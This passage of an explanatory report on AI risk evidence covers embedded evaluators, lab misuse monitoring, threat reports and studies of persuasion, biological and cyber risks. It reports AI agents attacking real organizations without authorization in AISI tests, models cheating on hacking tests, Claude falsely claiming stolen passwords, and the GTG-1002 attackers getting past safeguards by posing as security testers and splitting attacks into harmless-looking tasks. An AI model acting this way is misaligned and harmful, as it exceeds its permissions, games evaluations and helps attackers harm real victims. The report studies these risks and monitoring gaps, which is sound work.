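The scope of an evaluation probably affects the quality of its findings most. If a lab redacts a paragraph, the evaluators may be able to tell readers that something is missing, but if the contract excludes a question, there is no redaction to point out. Even perfect answers to the seven questions about Hugging Face wouldn't show how often OpenAI's agents behaved in similar ways. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators get any information they request unless the lab has a specific reason to refuse and explains it to them. That would help, since evaluators rarely know at the start what they will need.

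The length of an evaluation also matters, because evaluators need time to notice that their information is incomplete. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with periodic visits and follow-up after incidents as a temporary substitute. Evaluators who stay could also check whether the lab has fixed the problems they found. But after sharing an office with the lab's staff for a year, they may come to see problems as the staff do. Rotating some of the evaluators would reduce that risk, though the team would lose some of its knowledge of the lab's systems.

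Redaction rules vary widely. Some evaluators need approval for their whole text, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol, while others can challenge a redaction publicly, as METR can at Anthropic. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which studies misalignment risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, takes a useful middle course. It states that, except where it notes otherwise, no company's redactions removed anything important to its conclusions. This tells readers whether the redacted material would have changed the argument.

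Redactions do more damage in an AI risk evaluation than in a financial audit, where accountants can apply settled rules and readers roughly know what a clean opinion means. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, so talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. If so, other researchers need to see the evidence behind an evaluator's verdict so that they can dispute it. Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI request redactions of that evidence if it is confidential. Apollo can then say that the redactions make its case look weaker than it is, but readers can't check this.

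Escalation affects what happens to a finding more than it affects the finding's quality. An evaluator might discover a serious weakness that the lab's managers decide not to fix. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a named senior employee should be accountable for the lab's response, that unresolved concerns should go to the board or another oversight body, and that the most serious should eventually go to a government. They also want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every quarter and labs to report which recommendations they have adopted. Without a way to escalate, an evaluator who can't publish the details can do little except complain privately or resign.

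### What this means for released models

Embedded evaluators have so far mostly studied models in training and the agents that labs use internally. Charnock and colleagues focused on internal use because a lab's most capable models can cause harm there before any customer sees them. As a result, most of these assessments don't directly address how dangerous a released model is.

Some of what they find should still apply to released models. If training teaches a model to deceive the people who supervise it, releasing the model won't remove that tendency. An assessment of a lab's alignment tests, such as Transluce's, affects how far customers should trust the results in a system card. The summer exercise at OpenAI found a weakness involving Codex, which OpenAI both sells and uses internally, so the finding may also matter to customers. SecureBio's review for Anthropic concerns help with chemical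 and biological weapons, which is a danger mainly once outsiders can use the model.

Much of what evaluators learn from a lab's internal agents doesn't apply to its released models, because the internal agents run with different permissions and monitoring from a customer's. Evaluators who study them learn little about whether the public filters work or what people do with an open-weight copy. They also don't see what customers do. Anthropic's agreement with METR excludes customer data, so even six people with the access of a risk assessment team can't search the logs for how people misuse Claude.

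## What does monitoring of misuse reveal, and what does it miss?

Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team can search the customer logs that METR cannot access, and OpenAI and Google have similar teams. Security firms and police usually have to investigate misuse without a lab's logs.

### From a flagged message to a banned account

A lab has too many conversations for people to read them all, so a classifier first scores each exchange for signs of a forbidden use. If the score is high, the lab can block the answer immediately or send the case to an investigator. The investigator reads more of the account's history, compares it with outside information about known attackers, and looks for other accounts run by the same people. The lab may then ban the accounts, warn the victims, and share what it knows with the authorities and other companies. It also adjusts the classifier to catch the same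 pattern sooner.

As with the detector for GPT-2's text, most of a good classifier's alarms are false, because so few users are malicious. Suppose that 10 of 1,000,000 conversations are malicious. The classifier catches 90% of them, which is 9, and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,990, which is about 1,000. Investigators then have about 1,009 conversations to read, of which only 9 are malicious. At five minutes each, reading them all would take about 84 hours. If the lab banned every flagged user without reading the conversations, it would ban about 110 innocent people for each guilty one.

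Investigators can improve these odds by looking at whole accounts. If errors are independent, an honest user with 20 conversations has about a 2% chance of getting at least one false flag but only about a 0.02% chance of getting two or more. However, errors often aren't independent. For example, a penetration tester, who breaks into computer systems with the owner's permission, makes suspicious requests every working day and will collect flags as fast as a criminal hacker.

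Some criminal hackers also do legitimate security work. Anthropic's September 2026 report described an extortionist who claimed to have earned rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that the extortionist had also broken into.

### Summaries that hide the user

A classifier finds only what somebody has trained it to find. To learn what else people do with Claude, Anthropic built Clio, a system that describes patterns of use without showing staff the individual conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can be extracted from such summaries, sets out the main steps:

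1. A language model reads each conversation and notes something about it, such as what the user asked for, leaving out names and other personal details.
2. Software groups similar notes into clusters, and each cluster gets a summary.
3. The system drops clusters with few conversations or users, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations.
4. A language model grades each summary from 1 to 5 for how well it protects privacy.

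The third step protects people whose situation is so unusual that a summary would identify them, but it also hides rare misuse. The 10 malicious conversations in the calculation above would disappear unless they resembled enough innocent ones to end up in the same cluster. Clio is therefore better suited to finding habits that thousands of users share than to finding a rare malicious user.

Strauss and colleagues noted in 2025 that Clio covered people using Anthropic's app but not businesses that reach Claude through the API. A summary of ordinary chat may miss much serious misuse, since 80% of the banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

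Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) acknowledges that personal details could survive several privacy steps, especially if the steps fail in the same way. That is a reasonable worry when language models do both the redacting and the checking. A summary could also reveal something sensitive about a small community without identifying anyone in it.

### Evidence from outside the labs

Security firms usually start their investigations with a victim or with equipment an attacker has left exposed. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes an exposed server that Google's analysts found running a program called exploit_agent. The program compared the code of popular web applications before and after a security patch to find the flaw the patch had fixed, then wrote and launched an attack, all with no human involved.

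The program used models from several leading labs as well as models running locally. Each lab could have seen the requests to its own model, but not the rest of the operation. On the server, Google's analysts found the attack scripts, data stolen from victims and notes in Russian. They got this unusually full view because the operator had failed to secure the server.

Police can combine reports from many victims. On 13 November 2026 the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX, a freely available AI tool for penetration testing, since at least August. The targets included banks, hospitals, energy companies and government bodies.

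Outsiders often can't tell whether an attacker used AI, let alone which model. Google counted 22 attacks in August 2026 on flaws that had no patch yet, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025. AI may well explain part of the increase, but the count alone isn't enough to tell.

Public incident databases collect news stories, court cases and other accounts of harm involving AI. They include harm without an attacker, such as a chatbot encouraging a teenager to self-harm. But an incident is included only if somebody noticed it, connected it with AI and wrote about it, so the number of entries partly reflects how interested journalists are.

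Researchers can also study conversations users have agreed to share, sometimes in return for free use of a model. Other researchers can then check the findings, which they can't do with a lab's private logs. But people who plan crimes have little reason to volunteer, so donated conversations are more useful for studying bad medical advice than for studying fraud. Strauss and colleagues call the incident databases piecemeal and the available chat data either old or too heavily aggregated.

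### Misuse that nobody had thought to test for

An investigator reading logs can come across misuse that testers haven't thought to test for. OpenAI found the sexual stories about children this way, because the GPT-3 storytelling app sent its requests through OpenAI's servers. Tests for disinformation or spam would have missed them.

In October 2026, OpenAI banned accounts that belonged to a Russian influence operation in Latin America. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors and less often to generate fake material, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Researchers who measure how persuasively a model writes propaganda would not have discovered the report writing.

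OpenAI learned from the office work how the operators described their own activities. They had set up a fake think tank and hired local researchers who apparently didn't know whom they worked for. They had also impersonated an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews. After a Polish news report about one event, a far-right member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting that Bandera's supporters be barred from entering the country.

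OpenAI couldn't simply believe these reports, because the operators lied in them. The operators asked ChatGPT to find events in the target countries they could take credit for, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed*. A Peruvian news outlet confirmed that one of the school events took place, but OpenAI couldn't corroborate everything else. Anyone who relied on the logs alone would have overestimated the operation's reach.

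OpenAI still gave the operation the second-highest rating on a scale of how far influence operations spread, the highest it had given to any. Darren Linvill, who studies such campaigns at Clemson University, told reporters that the operators had used AI as a shortcut and that "it helped get them caught". More careful propagandists would write their own memos, and OpenAI would not see those memos by monitoring the use of its models.

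### The GTG-1002 case

The best-known case from a lab's logs involves GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how Anthropic detected the group in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days working out the extent of the operation. The attackers had targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

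The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses. Their software divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own, then gave the tasks to many copies of Claude. People chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. The sustained activity eventually led to the attackers' detection.

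A laboratory test could have shown that Claude was able to do each task. The logs showed that somebody had combined the tasks into a working operation against real targets, using mostly ordinary, freely available hacking tools. They also showed that Claude sometimes claimed to have stolen passwords that turned out not to work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

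The case also changed what Anthropic looks for. Guru and colleagues gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100, although it had used only 30 known attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers had each used. It stood out because of how its software connected the techniques, which an investigator who only counted them would have missed.

Outsiders had good reason to complain about the evidence. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical indicators, such as malicious web addresses, that other companies could search for on their own networks. It also attributed the attack to China without explaining how it reached that conclusion. AI CERTs, a company that sells training certificates, mentions researchers who urged caution because there was little independent validation.

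The most quoted number, Anthropic's estimate that AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, is also hard to interpret. Anthropic based it on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but didn't explain how it measured a unit of work. The estimate implies that humans did 10% to 20% of the work. In the two examples with timings, they account for roughly 3% to 5% of the time, if we pair the shortest human times with the shortest machine times and the longest with the longest. People may have done more in other phases, or Anthropic may have been measuring something other than time.

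Anthropic stood to gain from its account, which ended by recommending that defenders use AI. But it also had to admit that its product had helped spies break into government agencies, which a company is unlikely to invent. The campaign is therefore easy to believe, though we have only Anthropic's word for the attribution and the percentage.

The company's September 2026 report is easier to check. It includes excerpts of malicious code and prompts, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, and it gives technical indicators for at least one group, the suspected Russian spies who used Claude for phishing. That group had also taken control of hotel Wi-Fi systems to infect guests' devices, a method Microsoft had covered in its own report in July. Because the two companies had different evidence, their reports together support that part of the account better than either would alone.

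Even with the new details, a user of the social network X quoted in The National (2026) objected that Anthropic's claims "cannot be verified". The objection is fair for claims about how much Claude contributed, because only Anthropic has the full conversations. But it is too broad, because another company can look for the published indicators on its own network.

### What the threat reports count

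The newest reports from the three companies cover different things, so their numbers can't be added up or compared.

| Report | Coverage | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 10 September 2026 | Seven kinds of harm, from hacking to weapons development | At least 38 groups |
| OpenAI, 8 October 2026 | Influence operations from Russia and Iran | Two operations, number of accounts undisclosed |
| Google, 16 November 2026 | Attackers' use of Google's Gemini models and other companies' tools | Several thefts of AI access, some costing a victim over $100,000 in a day |

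The figure for Anthropic comes from a list beside Malpedia's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), an entry in a German catalog of malicious software. The list has 37 groups for the September report but does not include the hotel Wi-Fi attackers. The coverage of Google's report comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026).

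Anthropic chooses notable cases for its report, which affects how much attention each kind of harm gets. According to its table of contents, the report has 40 pages on influence operations and four on scams and fraud, but these page counts don't measure how common each kind of misuse is.

It is just as hard to infer a trend from OpenAI's totals. *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) reports more than 20 operations between January and October 2024. A year later, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports over 40 networks since February 2024. CoinGape's *OpenAI Bans Russia and Iran-Linked Accounts Over Secret Influence Operations* gives 30 since early 2024, but includes only influence operations. Misuse looks roughly steady from the first two figures, but they may only reflect how many cases OpenAI's investigators could finish and publish in a year.

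Guru and colleagues scored each banned account by adding points for the attacker's profile, Claude's contribution and the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year they studied to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Anthropic has since updated its classifiers to detect the behavior of the highest-scoring attackers, so future samples will probably contain more of them even if attackers don't change.

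A lab's interests can also influence which cases it publishes. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably from China. One group used ChatGPT to write posts blaming data centers for higher electricity bills. The other criticized American technology policy and had links to a network of fake accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised.

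OpenAI gave this activity the lowest rating for impact, and most of the posts got little or no response. OpenAI's models apparently hadn't written the false claims about ChatGPT. So OpenAI used a misuse report partly to answer an attack on itself, and gave prominence to an ineffective campaign against an industry it depends on. It disclosed the low impact and acknowledged people's real concerns about energy prices, but a reader could still easily conclude that opposition to data centers is largely Chinese. No outsider can check whether OpenAI left out more serious cases that were less useful to it.

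### How much does finding nothing prove?

Monitoring often finds no misuse, and how informative that result is depends on how likely the monitors were to find misuse if it existed. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that people are seriously misusing a model, and investigators then search and find no misuse. The more likely the search was to detect serious misuse, the further that estimate should fall.

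Suppose investigators think there is a 30% chance of serious misuse, then search for it and find nothing. If they had a 90% chance of detecting it, the probability that there was misuse and they missed it is 30% × 10% = 3%, and the probability that there was none is 70%. The chance of serious misuse is now 3 in 73, or about 4%. If they had only a 20% chance of detecting it, the first probability is 30% × 80% = 24%, and the chance of serious misuse is 24 in 94, or about 26%, which is little changed from 30%. OpenAI's search of online forums for misuse of GPT-2 was probably closer to the second case, at least for states and other skilled attackers.

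In September, Anthropic reported that it had found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, and said that safeguards greatly reduce their ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. The lack of such activity is some evidence that the safeguards work. But the report covered activity only until August, when Fable had been on sale for less than three months and few people had access to Mythos. Attackers may also have been satisfied with older models that refused less. Anyone skilled enough to get past the safeguards may also be able to avoid detection.

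To interpret such results, outsiders need a rough estimate of the detection rate, which they could get by comparing independent sources. If security firms traced break-ins to 20 users of one lab's model, and the lab had already banned 8 of them, its estimated detection rate would be about 40%. That estimate would probably be too high, because both the firms and the lab are more likely to catch careless attackers. Google's analysts say that the AI attack tools now in use are fast but leave obvious traces, and they expect stealthier ones.

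### Late, hidden or never recorded

Investigators usually find misuse after it has done damage. GTG-1002 had broken into several organizations before Anthropic banned its accounts. The Iranian operation in OpenAI's October report placed nearly 100 articles with real news outlets, under the names of seven invented journalists, between July 2025 and October 2026. With biological weapons, a single missed case could kill many people, so a lab can't rely on monitoring to discover whether its model is dangerous.

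Skilled attackers can make their activity look like somebody else's. The Chinese accounts in OpenAI's June report used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to get around the company's ban on access from China. Others steal a customer's access. Help Net Security reports that criminals resell stolen accounts through underground shops, and that one network of hijacked machines made millions of requests to language models in about 24 hours. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals used a stolen key for roughly three weeks. When access is stolen, the lab's records point to the victim, and cutting off the account may hurt a legitimate business.

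Attackers can also spread an operation across several labs' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they may use different models at different stages. An earlier report, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), describes a probable Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI could see the prompts but not the videos. Labs can piece together more of an operation by sharing information about the accounts they ban, but each lab still has to recognize its part as suspicious.

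When attackers run an open-weight model on their own hardware, the lab that released it has no usage logs to share. OpenAI says that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasizes running Chinese open-weight models locally. The operators it caught in June had used ChatGPT instead, and OpenAI didn't know why. If attackers who want to avoid detection move to open-weight models, the labs' logs could show less misuse even as total misuse rises. Security firms and police would then have to detect the misuse from the damage it causes.

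The labs' threat reports also focus on people with bad intentions. Strauss and colleagues point out that ordinary commercial uses, such as an app designed to keep lonely teenagers talking, can do comparable harm. A classifier for malicious requests wouldn't flag the teenagers' messages, and the company behind the app hasn't hacked anything.

### Should researchers see the logs?

Strauss and colleagues want outside researchers to have structured access to usage data, including logs and records of how a system handled each request. They point out that businesses already use standard software to monitor language models, which should make an interface for researchers easier to build. They think labs would probably need some legal protection, because the records could expose them to lawsuits.

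The case for giving researchers access to users' conversations is strong, since neither labs nor universities have published much on what happens after release. But users didn't write those conversations for researchers. People ask chatbots about illnesses, divorces and trouble at work, and removing their names may not protect them if the story is recognizable. An attacker's conversations may also contain data stolen from other people.

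The rarer a problem is, the more private conversations researchers would have to read to find it. Something that occurs in 1% of conversations will appear about 10 times in a random sample of 1,000. But if a type of misuse occurs in 10 out of a million conversations, researchers would need to read about 300,000 to have a 95% chance of finding even one example, and no ethics board should approve that much intrusion for a single example.

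For common problems, researchers may not need to read conversations. A researcher could submit a question, such as how often users ask about a drug dose and how often the model suggests seeing a doctor. The lab would run the analysis on its own servers, using a system like Clio, and return only totals for large groups. The researcher needs to choose the question, or the lab could avoid subjects that embarrass it. Someone outside the lab should also check the privacy protections and a sample of the labels a language model assigns to the conversations, because a model that misreads sarcasm or slang will produce precise but wrong totals.

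For rare misuse, a few vetted outsiders could go to the lab and read the case files of banned accounts and of some flagged accounts that investigators had cleared. In the first calculation, they would read at most about 1,009 conversations instead of 300,000. They could check whether the lab's published cases were representative and whether it had banned innocent people, though they would still see only what the classifier had flagged.

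Evaluators could pose as attackers to find out what the classifier misses. They would agree on limits with a few people at the lab, run simulated operations against the evaluators' own computers and count how many the investigators detect. This would expose no customer's data, so even METR could do it at Anthropic without changing the terms of its access. The lab could publish the detection rate without revealing the methods that escaped detection. The rate would apply only to attackers about as skilled as the evaluators, but it would help outsiders judge much better what it means when a lab reports that it has found nothing.

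## When all three have studied the same risk, have they agreed?

Labs, outside researchers and people who monitor misuse have all produced evidence on persuasion, biological weapons and cyberattacks. On each risk, some results look alarming and others reassuring. Most of these results are compatible, because the researchers tested different models, users or steps on the way to harm. In a few cases, though, a prediction failed or two sources contradict each other.

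### Persuasion and disinformation

In 2019 OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 for disinformation, and Cornell's findings about the model's credibility made the company more cautious. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) grades the model on biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the automation of AI research, but not on persuasion, so being very persuasive wouldn't trigger the restrictions that come with a high grade. Anthropic does test whether its models can run a simulated influence campaign.

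The best measurements come from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AISI and the University of Oxford. The researchers ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations, and registered their plans before collecting the data. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or a model that tried to persuade them, and rated it again. Half of the conversations lasted 14 minutes or more. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were chatting with a person or a model, and they measured each effect against a neutral chat about a nonpolitical topic.

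They recruited strong human competition and paid it well.

| Human persuaders | Background and incentives | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | £12 an hour, with a £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 career conversations, £140 an hour | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 tournament winners | The best of 1,154 entrants, with prizes of up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
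| 56 elite debaters | At least semifinalists in a major international contest, with about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for coaching. They practiced against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they did slightly better, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

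The AI lost its lead only when the researchers made it write about as much as a debater and take about as long, and it then tied with the coached debaters. Normally it answered within a second, with about 294 words. The limits cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12, and across all the groups that number correlated closely with how persuasive the conversation was. Whether the claims were true mattered less. Participants were nearly as likely to suspect an accurate persuader of making things up as an inaccurate one, which suggests that audiences can't be relied on to filter out disinformation themselves.

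In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. So the AI's advantage extended to behavior, at least when the sums were small.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. When the researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months.

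Evidence from real influence campaigns is mostly about posts and articles rather than conversations, and some of those campaigns drew little response. OpenAI rates the impact of the campaigns it exposes by how far they spread, not by how many people changed their minds. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert operations now use AI to hold text conversations with voters. That is much closer to what the researchers tested, but they don't estimate how many voters it reaches.

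Voters' attention is probably the main limit. A 14-minute conversation with each of 100,000 voters would take over 23,000 hours of their time, which would cost about £280,000 at the £12 an hour that the experiments paid. An open campaign could afford that, but a covert one could hardly pay people to listen. A campaign that relies on short social media posts can still produce them very cheaply, but it gives up the long, dense messages that seem to have given the AI its lead.

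The experiments can therefore be right even though some real campaigns drew a weak response, but they don't show that AI is already swaying elections. The 2019 fear was based on text that readers believed but that did little to change their views. The fear has a better basis today because researchers have shown that models can change people's views in conversation.

### Biological weapons

OpenAI has treated its leading models as "High" risk in biology since July 2025, as a precaution. A model reaches this level if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. To assess GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI relied mainly on four sets of written questions about laboratory problems, each with a threshold based on how human experts performed. Astra passed three of the four thresholds.

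One of those passes depended on how OpenAI treated refusals. Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly, below the 80% threshold, but its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted its many refusals as correct answers. OpenAI does this because a model may refuse a question it could have answered, but the adjusted score is an upper limit rather than a measurement. OpenAI also thinks two of the four tests may have become too easy to be useful, and acknowledges that laboratory studies might change its conclusion.

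SecureBio, which tested Astra before release, got similar results to OpenAI's on written questions. Astra scored a record 57.8% on SecureBio's virology test. OpenAI reported 56% on what appears to be the same test before adjusting for refusals, and 63% after. The lab and its invited evaluator broadly agree about what Astra knows, but neither result shows what a novice could do with that knowledge.

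*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory study of 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

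Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference too small to be meaningful. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but no difference was statistically significant in the full sample. Combining the evidence from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a slight reduction in the chance of success to more than a doubling.

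The overall result is weak evidence that AI doesn't help, because so few people in either group finished. The researchers calculated that if AI doubled the odds of finishing, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. More detailed records suggest that AI did help people get started. The researchers tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group completed the step.

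Active Site, of Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial, and one of the two senior authors works for METR. The funders included Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading labs. Each had a representative on the advisory board that authorized publication, and the researchers consulted the funders on parts of the design but did not give them control over it. Many readers would find the result reassuring, and the labs' industry body helped pay for it. But the researchers registered their main measure in advance and an independent statistician assigned the groups, which made the outcome hard to steer.

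A classification of "High" and a trial that finds no clear benefit can both be reasonable. A lab acting cautiously will restrict a model unless it can rule out serious help to novices, and a trial with so little power can't rule that out. The models have also changed. GPT-5 became available to participants only in the trial's last weeks, and OpenAI released Astra just over a year after the trial ended.

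Still, the trial should make labs less confident in written tests. By mid-2025, models already outperformed experts on several such tests, yet access to them did not clearly increase the number of novices who finished. Astra's higher scores on similar questions are therefore poor evidence that it would help novices much more. OpenAI suspects that a main obstacle for novices is a lack of hands-on skill that people usually learn from a teacher. But more than half of the internet-only group mastered growing cells, which experts had expected to be hard because it takes such skill. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

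Misuse monitoring adds little here. Anthropic blocked some users for work close to bioweapons research. Their cases show that skilled people bring sensitive projects to a model, but not whether the model could turn a beginner into a threat. Anthropic's own threshold is whether a model can replace rare experts, which concerns yet another group.

### Cyberattacks

On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI first raised the possibility that Astra had "Critical" hacking ability. It confirmed this on 1 September. A model counts as "Critical" if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

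Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected the score was inflated. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it had seen in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended, and Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system in a closed laboratory. They supervised it but offered no ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then realized this copy lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. It broke into the operating system in less than 12 hours.

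*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, also reports a large improvement. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But according to the system card, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

These results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account of the browser and the operating system. Astra may have had more time or help in OpenAI's tests, where it could use up to 64 additional agents, or the two companies may mean different things by "hardened". Readers can't settle the question because OpenAI hasn't named the products, which people could attack before the makers fix the flaws. The definition also requires success against "many" systems, and OpenAI describes only two in detail. If OpenAI overestimated Astra's abilities,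 the mistake led to stronger safeguards and a later release. That is better than underestimating them, though it also delayed people who wanted to use Astra for defense.

AISI's best-known results concern other models. Its simulated attack on a company network has 32 steps and starts with the attacker already inside. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported six successes in ten attempts for a newer version of Mythos Preview and three in ten for GPT-5.5. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could easily be luck. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second simulation, an attack on industrial equipment,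 which it did in three of ten attempts.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but that the tests couldn't show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Its simulations have no active defenders and don't penalize a model for setting off alarms, which might end the attack in a real company.

Real attackers succeeded with weaker models before any model finished AISI's simulation. The espionage group GTG-1002 broke into organizations with Claude's help in September 2025, about seven months earlier, but people directed its attacks. The simulation measures what a model can do alone, so a model that fails it could still help a competent hacker cause harm.

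Some of the newest evidence comes from models that attacked real systems without being asked to. After the break-in at Hugging Face, AISI, an outside research group, found that its own tests, which were meant to measure the danger, had caused similar incidents. In 10 of its 122 runs of one security challenge, an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber safeguards off.

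### Which disagreements are real?

Safeguards explain many of the apparent contradictions. Hong and colleagues switched off the safety classifiers, which is the right way to estimate what a model could contribute to an attack. A lab's logs mostly show what people do with the safeguards on, so a model can look dangerous in tests but rarely appear in threat reports. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. If so, the attack is good evidence about agents running without those safeguards but weak evidence about what a ChatGPT subscriber could have done.

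The clearest error was in forecasting how many novices would complete the core tasks in the trial by Hong and colleagues. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that about 40% of the AI group and 19% of the internet group would finish. Specialists and people with strong forecasting records, surveyed separately, predicted 27% and 12%. Both the researchers and those surveyed greatly overestimated how many would finish, and both expected AI to at least double the success rate. This matters for labs because they also rely on expert opinion. OpenAI, for example, surveyed 14 outside experts to help set the thresholds for three of its tests for "Critical" biological ability.

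OpenAI and AISI also got conflicting results about Astra's behavior. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test that gave models a very hard task and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack in 56% of runs and Astra in none. But AISI reported on 28 September that Astra carried out unauthorized software supply chain attacks in AISI's simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

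Both results can be correct, since the situations differed. OpenAI's test resembled the incident the company had just been through, and Astra may have improved most in situations like that one. But AISI's result undermines any general claim that Astra stays within its limits better than its predecessors. On 9 September, almost three weeks before AISI published, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that an absence of failures in its tests doesn't establish reliability elsewhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research similarly told NPR that it is very hard to know whether a result holds outside the setting in which evaluators obtained it.

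AISI has also found models cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. A high score may therefore partly reflect a shortcut that wouldn't exist in a real attack, though looking for shortcuts may itself make a model dangerous.

| | Persuasion | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab's finding | OpenAI gives persuasion no formal risk grade. Anthropic tests simulated influence campaigns | OpenAI rates Astra "High" as a precaution, mainly from written tests | OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" after it broke into a browser and an operating system |
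| Outside study | AI beat every group of human persuaders, but most of the effect faded within months | No clear benefit to novices from mid-2025 models, in a trial too small to rule one out | Models completed attacks on undefended simulated networks. Irregular saw Astra fail against fully hardened targets |
| Field evidence | Real campaigns have spread to varying degrees, with unknown effects on opinion | A few blocked accounts with unclear intentions | Break-ins by people using AI, and by agents that nobody had told to attack |
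| Different measurements | Paid conversations in the study, mostly posts and articles in the field | Answers to questions in the lab's tests, laboratory work by novices in the trial | Models working alone in simulations, often with human direction in real attacks |
| Error or real conflict | None clear | Forecasters greatly overestimated novices' success and the benefit of AI | Whether Astra can beat fully hardened targets, and whether it respects limits better than earlier models |

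## What does the law now require of each?

Most of the testing described so far happened because a lab agreed to it. By December 2026, though, the European Union and several American states had passed laws on the most advanced models, which place nearly all the duties on the lab. Illinois will soon require labs to hire outside auditors, but no law gives uninvited researchers a right to examine a model.

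### The European Union

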